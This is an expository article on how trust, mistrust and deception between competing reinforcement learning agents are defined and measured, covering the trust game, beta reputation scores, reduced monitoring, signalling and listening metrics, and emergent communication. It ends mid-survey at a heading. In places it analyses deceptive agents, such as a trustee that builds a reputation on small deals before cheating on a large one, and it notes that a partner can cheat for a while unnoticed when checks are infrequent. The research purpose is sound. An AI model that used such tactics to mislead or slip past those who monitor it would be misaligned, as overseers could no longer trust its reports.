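# Trust and mistrust between competing reinforcement learning agents

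## What does trust mean when the agents are learning and competing?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. The agents may move characters through a grid world, pick moves in a simple game or write text. Often their goals differ. One agent may then gain by relying on another, while the other may gain more by letting it down. Trust is the willingness to rely on another agent in this situation. The agent that makes itself vulnerable is the trustor, and the agent it relies on is the trustee. Trustworthiness is the trustee's disposition to honour that trust. Economists have long studied both in people, using small games played for money, and researchers have adopted the same games to study learning agents.

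### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the loop that a reinforcement learning (RL) agent repeats. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was for the task. Its policy is the rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each possible action. A learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the policy. The agent aims to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, so an action that brings little reward now can still be the right one. In a game that two agents play repeatedly, the state may be just what each of them did in the last round.

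Q-learning, one of the simplest such algorithms, keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. The number Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. In the common version the agent mostly takes the action with the highest number, and with a small probability it picks at random, so that it goes on trying things. After each round it revises the entry it has just used. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the rule:

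Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the agent's new state, and the last term is the highest entry for that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate the new experience replaces. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the next round's reward counts relative to this round's. Suppose the old entry is 0.5, the reward is 1.5, the best entry for the new state is 2, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The new entry is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (1.5 + 1.8), or 0.78. With γ at 0, future rewards don't count and the entry rises only to 0.60. γ matters a good deal for trust because an agent's reasons not to betray a partner lie mostly in later rounds.

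A single learner's estimates settle on the correct values, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state and that the environment stays the same. Other learners break the second condition. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with Rock-Paper-Scissors. If agent A always plays Rock, agent B should always play Paper, but A is learning too, and when A's policy changes, so does B's best response. Researchers call this the moving target problem, or non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can rise or fall while its own policy stays the same. The convergence guarantees of single-agent learning no longer hold. This is a problem for a trustor because its estimate of a trustee averages the past behavior of an agent that has kept changing, partly in response to the trustor.

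### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

Whether trust matters at all depends on how the agents' payoffs are related. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) divides games into those of pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too; those of pure conflict, where one agent's gain always comes with another's loss; and a broad middle group with mixed motives. The tables below show one small example of each, with the row player's payoff listed first and the column player's second.

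Two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must each pick a side share their interest fully:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither driver can gain at the other's expense, so neither needs to trust the other not to exploit it. They may still guess differently, or one may misread the other's signal. Dafoe and colleagues point out that even partners with identical interests need some common ground before a message means anything. Suspicion would not help with these failures of coordination or competence.

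In the game of matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match and Column wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, hence the name zero-sum. Trust is pointless here. Row would do better to ignore any message that Column wants it to hear, so neither has a reason to talk or listen. Row doesn't need Column's goodwill either, because if Row tosses its coin, its expected payoff is 0 whatever Column does. This holds strictly only for two players. With three players, two can usually gain by joining forces against the other, but each then has to consider whether its ally will keep to the agreement.

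The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of mixed motives. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, it looks like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The players' interests partly agree, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and partly conflict, because each would like to be the only one to defect. Most situations combine common and conflicting interests to some degree. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues also give the everyday example of a driver who blocks the road while waiting for a parking space. She would gladly let the cars behind her pass if she could be sure that none of them would take the space. In research on trust, "competing"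 agents are mostly in her position. They are rivals over something, but each could still gain from dealing with the other.

### Two games without a trustee

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. In the version in DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, each serves one year if both keep silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does. The payoff table has the same structure. Defecting earns 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.5 against a defector. Because defecting earns 0.5 more either way, two selfish players both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

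By this argument, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate has just as much reason to defect as one who fears the other will defect. An agent may therefore defect in a single round without mistrusting the other player, which makes the game a less direct test of trust than its popularity might suggest.

In the Stag Hunt, expectations decide everything. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues give these payoffs:

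| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

A hunter whose partner hunts the stag gains nothing by switching to the hare, since that lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The risk is in hunting the stag alone. If Row puts the probability that Column hunts the stag at p, then hunting the stag has an average payoff of p − 1.2 × (1 − p), which beats the hare's certain 0 only when p is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. A hunter who thinks the odds are even should therefore take the hare, although both would do better if they hunted the stag together.

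Two learning agents that begin by choosing at random will each find a willing partner half the time, which is too seldom to make hunting the stag worthwhile. In this early phase, hunting it leaves each agent worse off by 0.1 a round on average, and both may gradually switch to the hare before either has had a chance to prove reliable. They would then not rely on each other, even though neither had acted in bad faith.

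### The trust game

Unlike either of these games, the trust game separates the player who relies from the player who is relied upon. It goes back to the "investment game" in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). The trustor has an endowment and may send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent. The trustee then decides how much to return, and the game ends.

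Take an endowment of 1, a multiplier of 3 and a trustee who starts with nothing. If the trustor sends everything, the trustee holds 3, and the round can end in several ways:

| Trustor sends | Trustee returns | Trustor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing to return | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trustee who returns a third of what it holds gives the trustor back what it sent. If the trustee returns more than a third but not everything, both end up better off than if the trustor had kept its money.

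When selfish players meet only once, the trustee moves last and keeps all 3 units, because no later round can make up for what it would lose by returning any. A trustor who foresees this sends nothing, since it would end with 0 by sending its unit and 1 by keeping it. The same reasoning rules out a partial transfer, because the trustee would keep all 1.5 units that a transfer of 0.5 becomes. A larger multiplier does not help either, because it raises the payoff from betrayal as well as the payoff from reliance. The players end with a total of 1 unit when they could have shared 3.

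Real trustors seldom know exactly what a trustee will return, so Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, considered a trustee that returns a certain share of its holdings with a certain probability and otherwise returns nothing. Sending is profitable on average only if the product of the share, the probability and the multiplier is greater than 1. With a multiplier of 3 and a trustee that returns half when it returns anything, the probability has to exceed two thirds. They let an RL trustor play 20,000 rounds against such trustees. It learned to send nothing to a trustee that returned half its holdings half the time (a product of 0.75), and to send its whole endowment to one that returned everything half the time (a product of 1.5).

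The trustor's behaviour fits the theory, but the trustee in these simulations followed a script and did not learn, so the trustor learned a fixed payout rate. If the trustee is instead a selfish learner that gives no weight to future rewards, the payout rate changes. The trustee learns that it earns 3 by keeping everything and 1.5 by returning half, so it returns less and less, and a trustor that had begun to send eventually stops.

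People do not behave like the selfish player of the textbook. Berg and colleagues gave both players $10, tripled the transfers and had strangers play once under full anonymity, which rules out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as explanations. According to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary on the economics teaching site EconPort, 30 of the 32 trustors sent something. On average, trustors sent $5.16 and got back about 50 cents less. Zheng, Ou and colleagues put the usual averages at about half the endowment sent and roughly 37 per cent returned, close to the third at which a trustor breaks even when the multiplier is 3. Trust therefore often earns no money, and trustworthiness in a single encounter never does, as Ashraf et al. (2006) observe in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*. They mention social norms and the pleasure of being kind among the possible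 motives. An RL agent trained only on its own payoff has no such motives unless its designer writes them into the reward, so it is closer to the selfish player than most people are. Even such agents can learn to trust when they meet repeatedly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, found high levels of trust between two Q-learners that did so.

### Trust, cooperation and mistrust

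In the trust game, a trustor trusts when it sends its 1 unit with no way to make the trustee return anything. A trustee is trustworthy, at least on that occasion, when it returns 1.5 units although it could have kept 3. An agent can trust without being trustworthy. Zheng, Ou and colleagues distinguish four strategies for players who take both roles in turn, and one of them is to trust as trustor and betray as trustee.

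Agents cooperate when they act in ways that make them jointly better off, and they can do this without trust. If a contract forces the trustee to return 1.5, the trustor will send its endowment even to a trustee it knows is a cheat. DeepMind's researchers built a game called Gathering, in which two learning agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. The agents left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often as apples grew scarce. Their restraint when apples were plentiful is weak evidence of trust, because firing brought little then and neither agent may have had much reason to attack.

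Mistrust is harder to recognise, because it shows itself as something that does not happen. Imagine two trustors that both send nothing. The first has sent money many times and lost it, so its entry for sending has sunk well below its entry for keeping. The second hardly ever tried sending and never met a trustee that paid. Only the first withholds its money because it expects exploitation. The second has simply never learned to rely on anyone. A measure of trust that records only the amount sent would give both the same score. ("Expects" is a modest word here. For a Q-learner it refers to numbers in a table, and nothing in the argument requires deliberate reasoning.)

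### Cheap talk

Suppose now that the trustee can send a message before the trustor decides, and promises to return half. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". In a single round of the trust game the promise is worthless, because a trustee profits from being believed whether it intends to return half or keep everything, and so will make the promise either way.

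Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a firm that has to place an applicant, Sally, in either a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she is happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, so the firm can believe her. If the demanding job is better paid and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and her claim tells the firm nothing. In both cases the claim itself doesn't directly affect her payoff, so its credibility depends on whether she gains from a false belief. By the same test, an announcement of "stag" in the Stag Hunt is fairly credible, because with the payoffs above, a hunter who secretly goes for the hare gets 0 whatever the other hunter does and gains nothing by lying.

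Farrell and Rabin describe a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker sends random messages and the listener ignores them. Neither can do better by changing alone, even when their interests fully align. Farrell and Rabin think this absurd for people who share a language. But learning agents that start without a language send random messages at first, and a listener loses nothing by ignoring them. If the listener still ignores its partner after thousands of rounds, the partner may have lied to it, or the messages may never have come to mean anything.

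## How can trust between agents be defined and measured?

To find out which of the two happened, an experimenter needs a definition of trust that yields a number. Frattolillo, Brandizzi and colleagues, in *Towards Computational Models for Reinforcement Learning in Human-AI teams*, cite a survey that found more than 300 definitions across research fields. Most definitions that researchers have applied to artificial agents fall into three families. The first equates trust with a cooperative choice, such as sending money in the trust game. The second treats it as a belief or numerical score within the trustor. The third equates it with a decision to stop checking what the trustee does. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, defend the third and object to the other two.

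### Trust as a cooperative choice

Experimental economists usually take the amount sent in the trust game as a measure of trust, and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness. Both measures depend only on behavior, so they work equally well for a student, a Q-table and a neural network. The trustor also has a real stake, because it loses what it sent if it misjudges its trustee.

Perret and colleagues object that this confuses cooperation with one of its causes. A trustor may send money because it expects some back or for other reasons, and the amount sent doesn't distinguish between them. Ashraf et al. measured one of the other reasons. They had students in Russia, South Africa and the United States play the trust game and a version in which the recipient could return nothing. The students sent an average of 45 of their 100 units in the trust game. They still sent 24 when nothing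 could come back, which can't reflect trust because the recipient had no decision to make.

Ashraf et al. estimated how far kindness and expectations each explained the differences between people, and found that expectations explained most of them, though kindness mattered too. They did not treat the 21-unit difference between the two figures as trust, because that would assume that the two motives simply add up. They also asked the trustors what they expected to get back. Of those who sent something, 38 per cent expected to get back less than they had sent. By the usual measure these trustors showed trust, although they expected to lose money.

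Designers often build something like kindness into an RL agent's reward. Suppose a trustor's reward is its own payoff plus half of the trustee's. Keeping its unit gives it a reward of 1, while sending the unit to a trustee that keeps all 3 gives it 0 + 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. It will therefore send the unit even to a trustee it expects to cheat. Exploration has a similar but smaller effect. A Q-learner that chooses randomly between "send" and "keep" in 10 per cent of rounds will send in about 5 per cent of rounds even if sending is sure to lose.

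The objection is a good one, but it applies mainly to a single measurement of the amount sent. An experimenter can change one thing about the trustee, such as its ability to return anything, and see whether the trustor sends less. This takes a second experiment and a good deal of statistics with people, but little effort with a trained agent, because the experimenter can run identical copies of the trustor against trustees that differ only in that respect.

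### Trust as a state of the trustor

Trust can also mean whatever leads the trustor to send the money. In the best-known account of this kind in research on artificial agents, the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone treat trust as a mental state made up of beliefs and goals concerning the trustee. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that such socio-cognitive models separate the belief that a partner is competent from the belief that it is willing to cooperate. This distinction matters a great deal between competitors, because an unwilling partner fails when failing benefits it, rather than more or less at random as an incompetent one does.

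Jøsang (2009) distinguishes evaluation trust from decision trust. Evaluation trust is the probability the trustor assigns to the trustee doing something that the trustor's welfare depends on, a definition that goes back to the sociologist Diego Gambetta. Decision trust is the trustor's willingness to depend on the trustee even though it may turn out badly. A trustor can think a trustee is 90 per cent reliable and still refuse to depend on it, because a single failure would ruin the trustor.

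Evaluation trust is easy to turn into a number when the trustee has a record. The standard formula comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who designed it for online marketplaces:

score = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2)

A trustee that has kept 8 promises and broken 2 gets 9/12, or 0.75. The added 1 and 2 stand for the state of knowledge before any evidence, when every reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A stranger therefore gets 1/2. Each observation shifts the estimate, by less and less as the record grows. (The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible reliability is, given the record. The score is its mean.)

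A trustor has to combine the score with the payoffs to decide whether to send. If the trustee promises to return half of a tripled transfer, the trustor breaks even at a score of two thirds. At a score of 0.75, it gets back 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 on average for each unit sent, so it should send. At a stranger's score of 0.5, it gets back only 0.75 and should keep its money. But a trustor that follows this rule strictly will never send anything to a stranger, and it can't learn whether the stranger is reliable without accepting some early losses.

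The plain score has several weaknesses, and Jøsang and Ismail give remedies for some of them. One is that it ignores order. Agents that learn change over time, so an old promise tells a trustor less than a recent one. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the existing counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before they add each new observation. With a factor of 1 nothing fades, and with a factor of 0 only the last observation counts. Another weakness is that a broken promise over a penny weighs as much as one over a fortune, and here they let the weight of an observation grow with the value of the transaction. The scores below follow from their formulas:

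| Record | Treatment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Plain | 0.50 |
| 2 kept, 0 broken | Plain | 0.75 |
| 8 kept, 2 broken | Plain | 0.75 |
| 8 kept, then 2 broken | Forgetting factor 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 2 broken, then 8 kept | Forgetting factor 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 8 kept with 1 unit at stake, 2 broken with 10 at stake | Weighted by stake | 0.30 |

The same ten promises can thus put a trustee well above or well below the two-thirds mark. Weighting by stake helps against a trick that competing agents have an incentive to learn, which is to build a good reputation on small deals and then cheat on a large one. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by rating each other favourably and by making honest sales first. Weighting makes a reputation built on small sales count for less, but it can't expose a seller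 that has not yet had a large sale to cheat on.

The table also contains two trustees with a score of 0.75, one with a record of two promises and one with a record of ten. The standard deviation around the score is 0.19 for the shorter record and 0.12 for the longer one. The difference in standard deviation is larger at 0.5, which is the score of both a complete stranger and a trustee that has kept 50 promises and broken 50. An experimenter who reports the size of the record along with the score can therefore distinguish mistrust, such as a score of 0.2 after many observations, from lack of acquaintance, such as a score of 0.5 after none.

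All this works because the programmer wrote the score into the agent. A learning agent usually has no such score. The closest equivalent in a Q-learner is the difference between its Q-table entries for sending and keeping. Anyone can read those entries, but they estimate reward, not reliability. With γ at 0, an entry of 1.125 for sending could come from a trustee that returns 1.5 three times in four or from one that returns 1.125 every time. A neural network doesn't even have an entry to read, because whatever the agent has learned about its partner is spread over many weights. Perret and colleagues' main objection to internal definitions is that the state may exist, but nobody can observe it in an interpretable form. They add that this is as true of people as of current language-model agents.

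It may be possible to read an agent's trust from its network. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained small models, called probes, to predict an opponent's next move from the activity in an agent's network. A similar probe might recover something like an estimate of the opponent's reliability. But a successful probe shows only that the network contains this information. The agent may not use it when deciding, so the experimenter still has to look at what the agent does.

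Frattolillo and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. They define trust, for a particular task, as a function of the trustor's observation, the trustee's action and the reward, and optionally the trustor's belief and the messages between the two agents. They leave the function open because they think any specific measure has to fit its domain. Listing these inputs does at least show how much a transfer or a score leaves out.

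### Trust as reduced monitoring

People who trust a colleague stop checking her work. Perret and colleagues base their definition of trust on this observation, and they find versions of it in several older theories. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a shortcut that saves people from working out every way an interaction might go. In the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo's account of trust between artificial agents, more trust means less effort spent on supervision. Castelfranchi and Falcone also have a notion of "strict trust" that excludes monitoring, so their work partly shares this view.

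Monitoring here means using time or other resources to find out what another agent did, or whether what it said was true. Perret and colleagues point out that this is often difficult, although game theorists usually assume that players can see each other's moves without effort. A buyer may need a lot of time to tell whether goods are genuine, and the seller's reviews may be fake. Checking on an AI agent may involve simulating how its source code runs. In Perret and colleagues' evolutionary model, a trusting agent checks every round until it has seen a set number more cooperative moves than defections, and then checks only occasionally.

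For a single agent, the natural measure is the fall in its rate of checking:

trust = 1 − (checks per round on this partner) / (checks per round on a stranger)

An agent that checks strangers in 8 rounds out of 10 and a proven partner in 2 out of 10 gets a value of 0.75. This number doesn't depend on whether the agent cooperates, whereas the amount sent does. Observers can also measure it without access to the agent's beliefs, so it works for any kind of agent.

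The comparison with a stranger is essential because a low rate of checking has many causes. An agent that always defects or always cooperates never checks anybody, since nothing it learned would change its next move. A trustor that keeps its money also has nothing to check, so the measure applies only to an agent that continues to rely on its partner.

Whether an agent checks its partner's report depends on how much reward it loses by checking, as well as on how much it trusts the partner. Suppose the agent loses 2 units of reward if it acts on a false report, and a check always reveals the truth. If it thinks the report is true with probability q, it loses 2 × (1 − q) on average by not checking. At q = 0.9 that is 0.2, so the agent should check if it loses 0.1 units by checking and should not if it loses 0.5. Raising the loss from checking from 0.1 to 0.5 would therefore stop the agent from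 checking even if its trust in its partner stayed the same. An experimenter has to hold both losses fixed before interpreting a change in checking as a change in trust.

A more basic limitation is that the definition only works where checking is possible and lowers the agent's payoff. If an agent can check without giving up any payoff, it has no reason to stop when it trusts the other agent. If checking is impossible, as with a promise about a future move, no agent checks, whether it trusts or not. The trust game in its usual form has no monitoring, because the trustor sees what it gets back without giving up any payoff. Perret and colleagues' measure therefore works for any kind of agent but not in every game, and researchers who want to use it often have to add a checking option to the game.

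Trust in this sense also affects what the trustor can learn. An agent that checks one round in ten needs ten rounds on average to discover that its partner has started to cheat. During those rounds, its measured trust is high even though its partner's trustworthiness is zero.

### Signalling and listening

In many experiments, agents can only exchange messages and act, and cannot send money or check on each other. Researchers have developed two measures for this case. Signalling measures how much a speaker's messages depend on what it sees or is about to do. Listening measures how much messages change what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues introduced the two as "positive signaling" and "positive listening", and regard both as prerequisites of communication.

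The usual yardstick for both is mutual information, which states how much one learns about one quantity by observing another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and the result is in bits. It is 0 if the two quantities are independent. For signalling, Y is the speaker's message and X is the state it observes. For listening, X is the message and Y is the receiver's action.

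Suppose a speaker sees whether a reward lies behind the left or the right door, each equally often, and then says "left" or "right". Its signalling is 1 bit whether it always tells the truth or always lies, because either way the message determines where the reward is, so signalling does not measure truthfulness. If the speaker says "left" every time, its signalling is 0. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the general rule that signalling is highest when the speaker's message is fully predictable from its situation and every message is equally common over all situations.

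Now take a receiver that hears each message half the time and opens the door it names in 90 per cent of cases. The joint frequencies are:

| | Opens left | Opens right |
|---|---|---|
| **Hears "left"** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Hears "right"** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If messages and actions were independent, every cell would hold 0.25. The two large cells contribute 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or 0.763, and the two small ones 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or −0.232. Their sum, about 0.53 bits, measures the receiver's listening. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy (the average uncertainty, in bits) of either quantity (*Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels*, 2023). The maximum here is 1 bit, so this receiver reaches about 53 per cent of it.

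A receiver that opens the other door in 90 per cent of cases has the same table with its columns swapped. The same four numbers enter the sum, and its listening is again 0.53 bits. One receiver believes what it hears and the other believes the opposite, but the measure is identical. Pairing each receiver with a truthful speaker and with a liar gives four cases:

| Speaker | Receiver | Signalling | Listening | Receiver finds the reward |
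|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | Follows 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Always truthful | Does the opposite 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| Always lies | Follows 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| Always lies | Does the opposite 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 90% |

These are well-placed trust, misplaced mistrust, successful deception and justified mistrust. Signalling and listening can't tell them apart.

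In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) measured how far a message moves the receiver's action probabilities from their average over all possible messages. For both receivers above, this again comes to 0.53 bits. The researchers took a more hopeful view of influence, arguing that influence through messages must help the receiver. The receiver can ignore any message, and because it learns only from its own reward, it will pay attention only to messages that help it earn more.

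The receiver that inverts a liar's messages is consistent with this argument, since the messages are useful to it, but it earns more because it does not believe them. So even if Jaques and colleagues are right that influence implies usefulness, it doesn't follow that influence implies trust. The argument also assumes that the receiver has adapted to the speaker's current behaviour. A receiver that learned to follow an honest speaker keeps following for a while after the speaker begins to lie, and its listening stays at 0.53 bits while its success drops from 90 per cent to 10.

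One could count only useful influence. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* measures listening by how often a message turns a wrong choice into the right one. A receiver that guesses without a message is wrong half the time. A receiver that follows a truthful speaker corrects 90 per cent of these errors, or 45 per cent of all decisions, while one that follows a liar corrects only 5 per cent of all decisions. This measure separates help from harm, but it does not distinguish trust from justified mistrust, because a receiver that inverts a liar's messages also scores 45 per cent.

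How often the receiver does what the message recommends would distinguish trust from mistrust, but this measure only makes sense if the messages have an established meaning. When agents invent their own code during training, an apparent liar and a receiver that appears to do the opposite may simply have swapped the meanings of the two messages, in which case there is no lying or suspicion. To speak of trust, an experimenter has to fix the meaning independently, either by using natural language or messages that name the available actions, or by first training the receiver with a partner that shares its interests.

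It is hard to measure even whether one agent listens to another, because counting how often messages and actions occur together can miss listening completely. Lowe and colleagues describe two agents whose payoffs change at random every round. One always announces its move truthfully, and the other picks the best reply. Because the best reply to the same message varies between rounds, the messages and replies appear unrelated over many rounds, although the receiver used every message. They therefore recommend measuring the causal influence of communication, which means changing the message, keeping everything else in the round as it was, and checking whether the action changes. Cutting the channel is less informative. A network may do worse only because its input looks unfamiliar, and *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adds that a channel can help agents learn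 just by giving their networks extra capacity.

Signalling can also arise by accident. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents in games of this kind, with partly conflicting interests, and found that the agents' messages carried information about their next moves. In games with two moves each, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next move was 0.20. It was still 0.20 when they made communication useless by replacing every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. It dropped to 0.03 only when they gave each agent separate networks for moves and messages. In a shared network, the part that chose the next move also affected the message, so the messages revealed the agent's plans without benefiting either side. In 89 per cent of test games with two moves, changing the message had practically no effect on the receiver's reply.

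Low listening in this case was not mistrust. Each agent could see both sets of payoffs, and the probes predicted the opponent's move from these about as well without the message as with it. The messages were informative, but the receiver could work out most of that information alone.

### Tests for a measure of trust

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) set out four tests for a behavioural measure of trust, in an experiment where language models could pay to check a teammate's work. The measure should depend on history, showing more reliance on a partner with a good record than on one with no record. It should be specific to a partner, so that it can register a loss of trust in one agent but not in the others. It should record costly behaviour, because answering a questionnaire commits an agent to nothing. It should also be separable from the trustor's own competence, because an agent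 that already knows the solution may leave a teammate's answer unchecked without trusting the teammate.

The measures do rather differently on these tests:

| Measure | Depends on history | Specific to a partner | Costly | Separate from the trustor's competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent, one anonymous round | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amount sent, repeated rounds | If the trustor remembers or keeps learning | If it meets several trustees | Yes | Yes |
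| Beta score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signalling | Describes the speaker only | Describes the speaker only | No | Describes the speaker only |
| Listening | If the speaker's record varies | If there are several speakers | If acting on a false message hurts | If the receiver cannot find the answer alone |
| Reduced checking | If compared with a no-history baseline | If each check has a known target | Yes | If the trustor cannot know the answer beforehand |

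The classic trust game deliberately leaves out the players' shared history and the partner's identity, because Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe wanted strangers who would never meet again. They ran a second version in which every player received a report on how 32 earlier pairs had behaved. Trustors then sent only 20 cents more on average, according to EconPort. Because the report covered other people, it could change what trustors thought of trustees in general, but it contained no information about the trustee they faced.

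The beta score is based only on a particular partner's history, but computing it involves no risk, so it is evidence of trust only when the agent risks something by relying on it. Listening usually fails as evidence of trust because most experiments have one speaker and no record to vary. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand, and a single message that changes the agent's behaviour at all satisfies Lowe and colleagues' definition. Lowe and colleagues' own agents also show how listening fails on competence.

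Reduced checking can pass all four tests, but only in an experiment designed for it. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, which controls for differences in the models' natural caution. Chen also recorded whom the agents checked and how often, because an agent that cut back only to save money would check everyone less.

The no-history baseline for RL agents has to account for two places where they can carry history. A Q-learner stores it in its table, which it updates every round. A trained network whose weights are fixed can respond to a partner's record only if that record is in its input or memory. Without the record, the network may still rely on partners in general because of its training, but it treats the most and least reliable partners alike.

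Chen's tests leave out the trustee's competence. In that experiment, the teammate followed a script and the whole team shared the goal of escaping, so a wrong answer was an error that benefited nobody. Between competitors, a false report may be a mistake or a deliberate tactic, and a trustor that just counts false reports will treat both the same way. An experimenter can test whether an agent distinguishes between them by giving it two partners with equally accurate records, where only one partner would gain from misleading it. If the agent checks that partner more often, it is responding to the partner's incentive to mislead as well as to its record.

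## Why did research study communication channels rather than trust?

An experiment of this kind needs two agents with different interests, one of which can mislead the other. The researchers who began training neural networks to communicate in 2016 hardly ever built such a pair. Their agents formed a single team, and nobody yet knew whether the team could invent a useful code at all. This work grew into a field of its own, deep multi-agent reinforcement learning with communication, in which researchers study what agents should send, when, and to whom. ("Deep" means that the agents use neural networks instead of tables.)

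### What to send: DIAL and CommNet

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) gave each agent a private observation and a narrow channel for discrete messages. The messages had no meaning at first and did not directly affect the reward, which all the agents shared.

Even agents with identical interests find it hard to agree on a code. Suppose a sender sees one of four states and can send one of four messages, and the receiver must pick the one of four actions that suits the state. The sender can assign messages to states in 256 ways, and the receiver can assign actions to messages in as many. Only 24 of the 65,536 combinations always succeed, or about one in 2,700. If the sender tries a sensible code but the receiver still responds badly, both get a poor reward and the sender learns to drop the code. Foerster and colleagues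 point out that random exploration therefore seldom finds a protocol.

They proposed two methods. In the simpler one, RIAL, a message is just another action, and the sender uses Q-learning to find out which message pays. The other method, DIAL (short for differentiable inter-agent learning), connects the two networks during training, so that the sender's output m runs straight into the receiver's network as a real number. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. In DIAL this calculation continues through the channel into the sender:

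∂(receiver's error)/∂(sender's weight) = ∂(receiver's error)/∂m · ∂m/∂(sender's weight)

A sender trained with DIAL learns in which direction it should have changed its message to help the receiver, whereas one trained with RIAL learns only how well the round went.

After training, the channel carries a single bit, which is 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. To prepare the agents for this, Foerster and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to m during training. This noise changes the sign of a message of 0.5 about 40 per cent of the time, but of a message of 6 only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The sender therefore learns to use large positive or negative numbers, which can still be told apart when reduced to one bit.

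In the same year, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, presented CommNet, whose agents exchange continuous vectors (lists of numbers) instead of bits. Each agent's network has a hidden state h, a vector that summarises what the agent has seen. Before acting, agent j receives the average of the other agents' hidden states:

c_j = (1 / (J − 1)) · Σ h_i, summed over all agents i other than j

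The network combines the average of the messages each agent receives with that agent's own hidden state to form a new hidden state. This exchange can repeat before the agents act. Because averaging is differentiable, gradients pass through it from every receiver to every sender.

In one test, the researchers drew five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each pulled one of five levers. The team's reward rose with the number of different levers pulled. Agents trained by RL without communication covered 59 per cent of the levers on average, and CommNet agents covered 94 per cent. Random pulling would have covered 67 per cent, so the agents without communication were a weak baseline, but the gain is large against either figure. In another test, cars crossed a junction while seeing only the cells next to them. With the simplest type of network, communication cut the share of runs with a collision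 from 20.6 to 2.2 per cent. Cars that could see no other car still got through without a collision in 90 per cent of runs.

### When to send, and to whom
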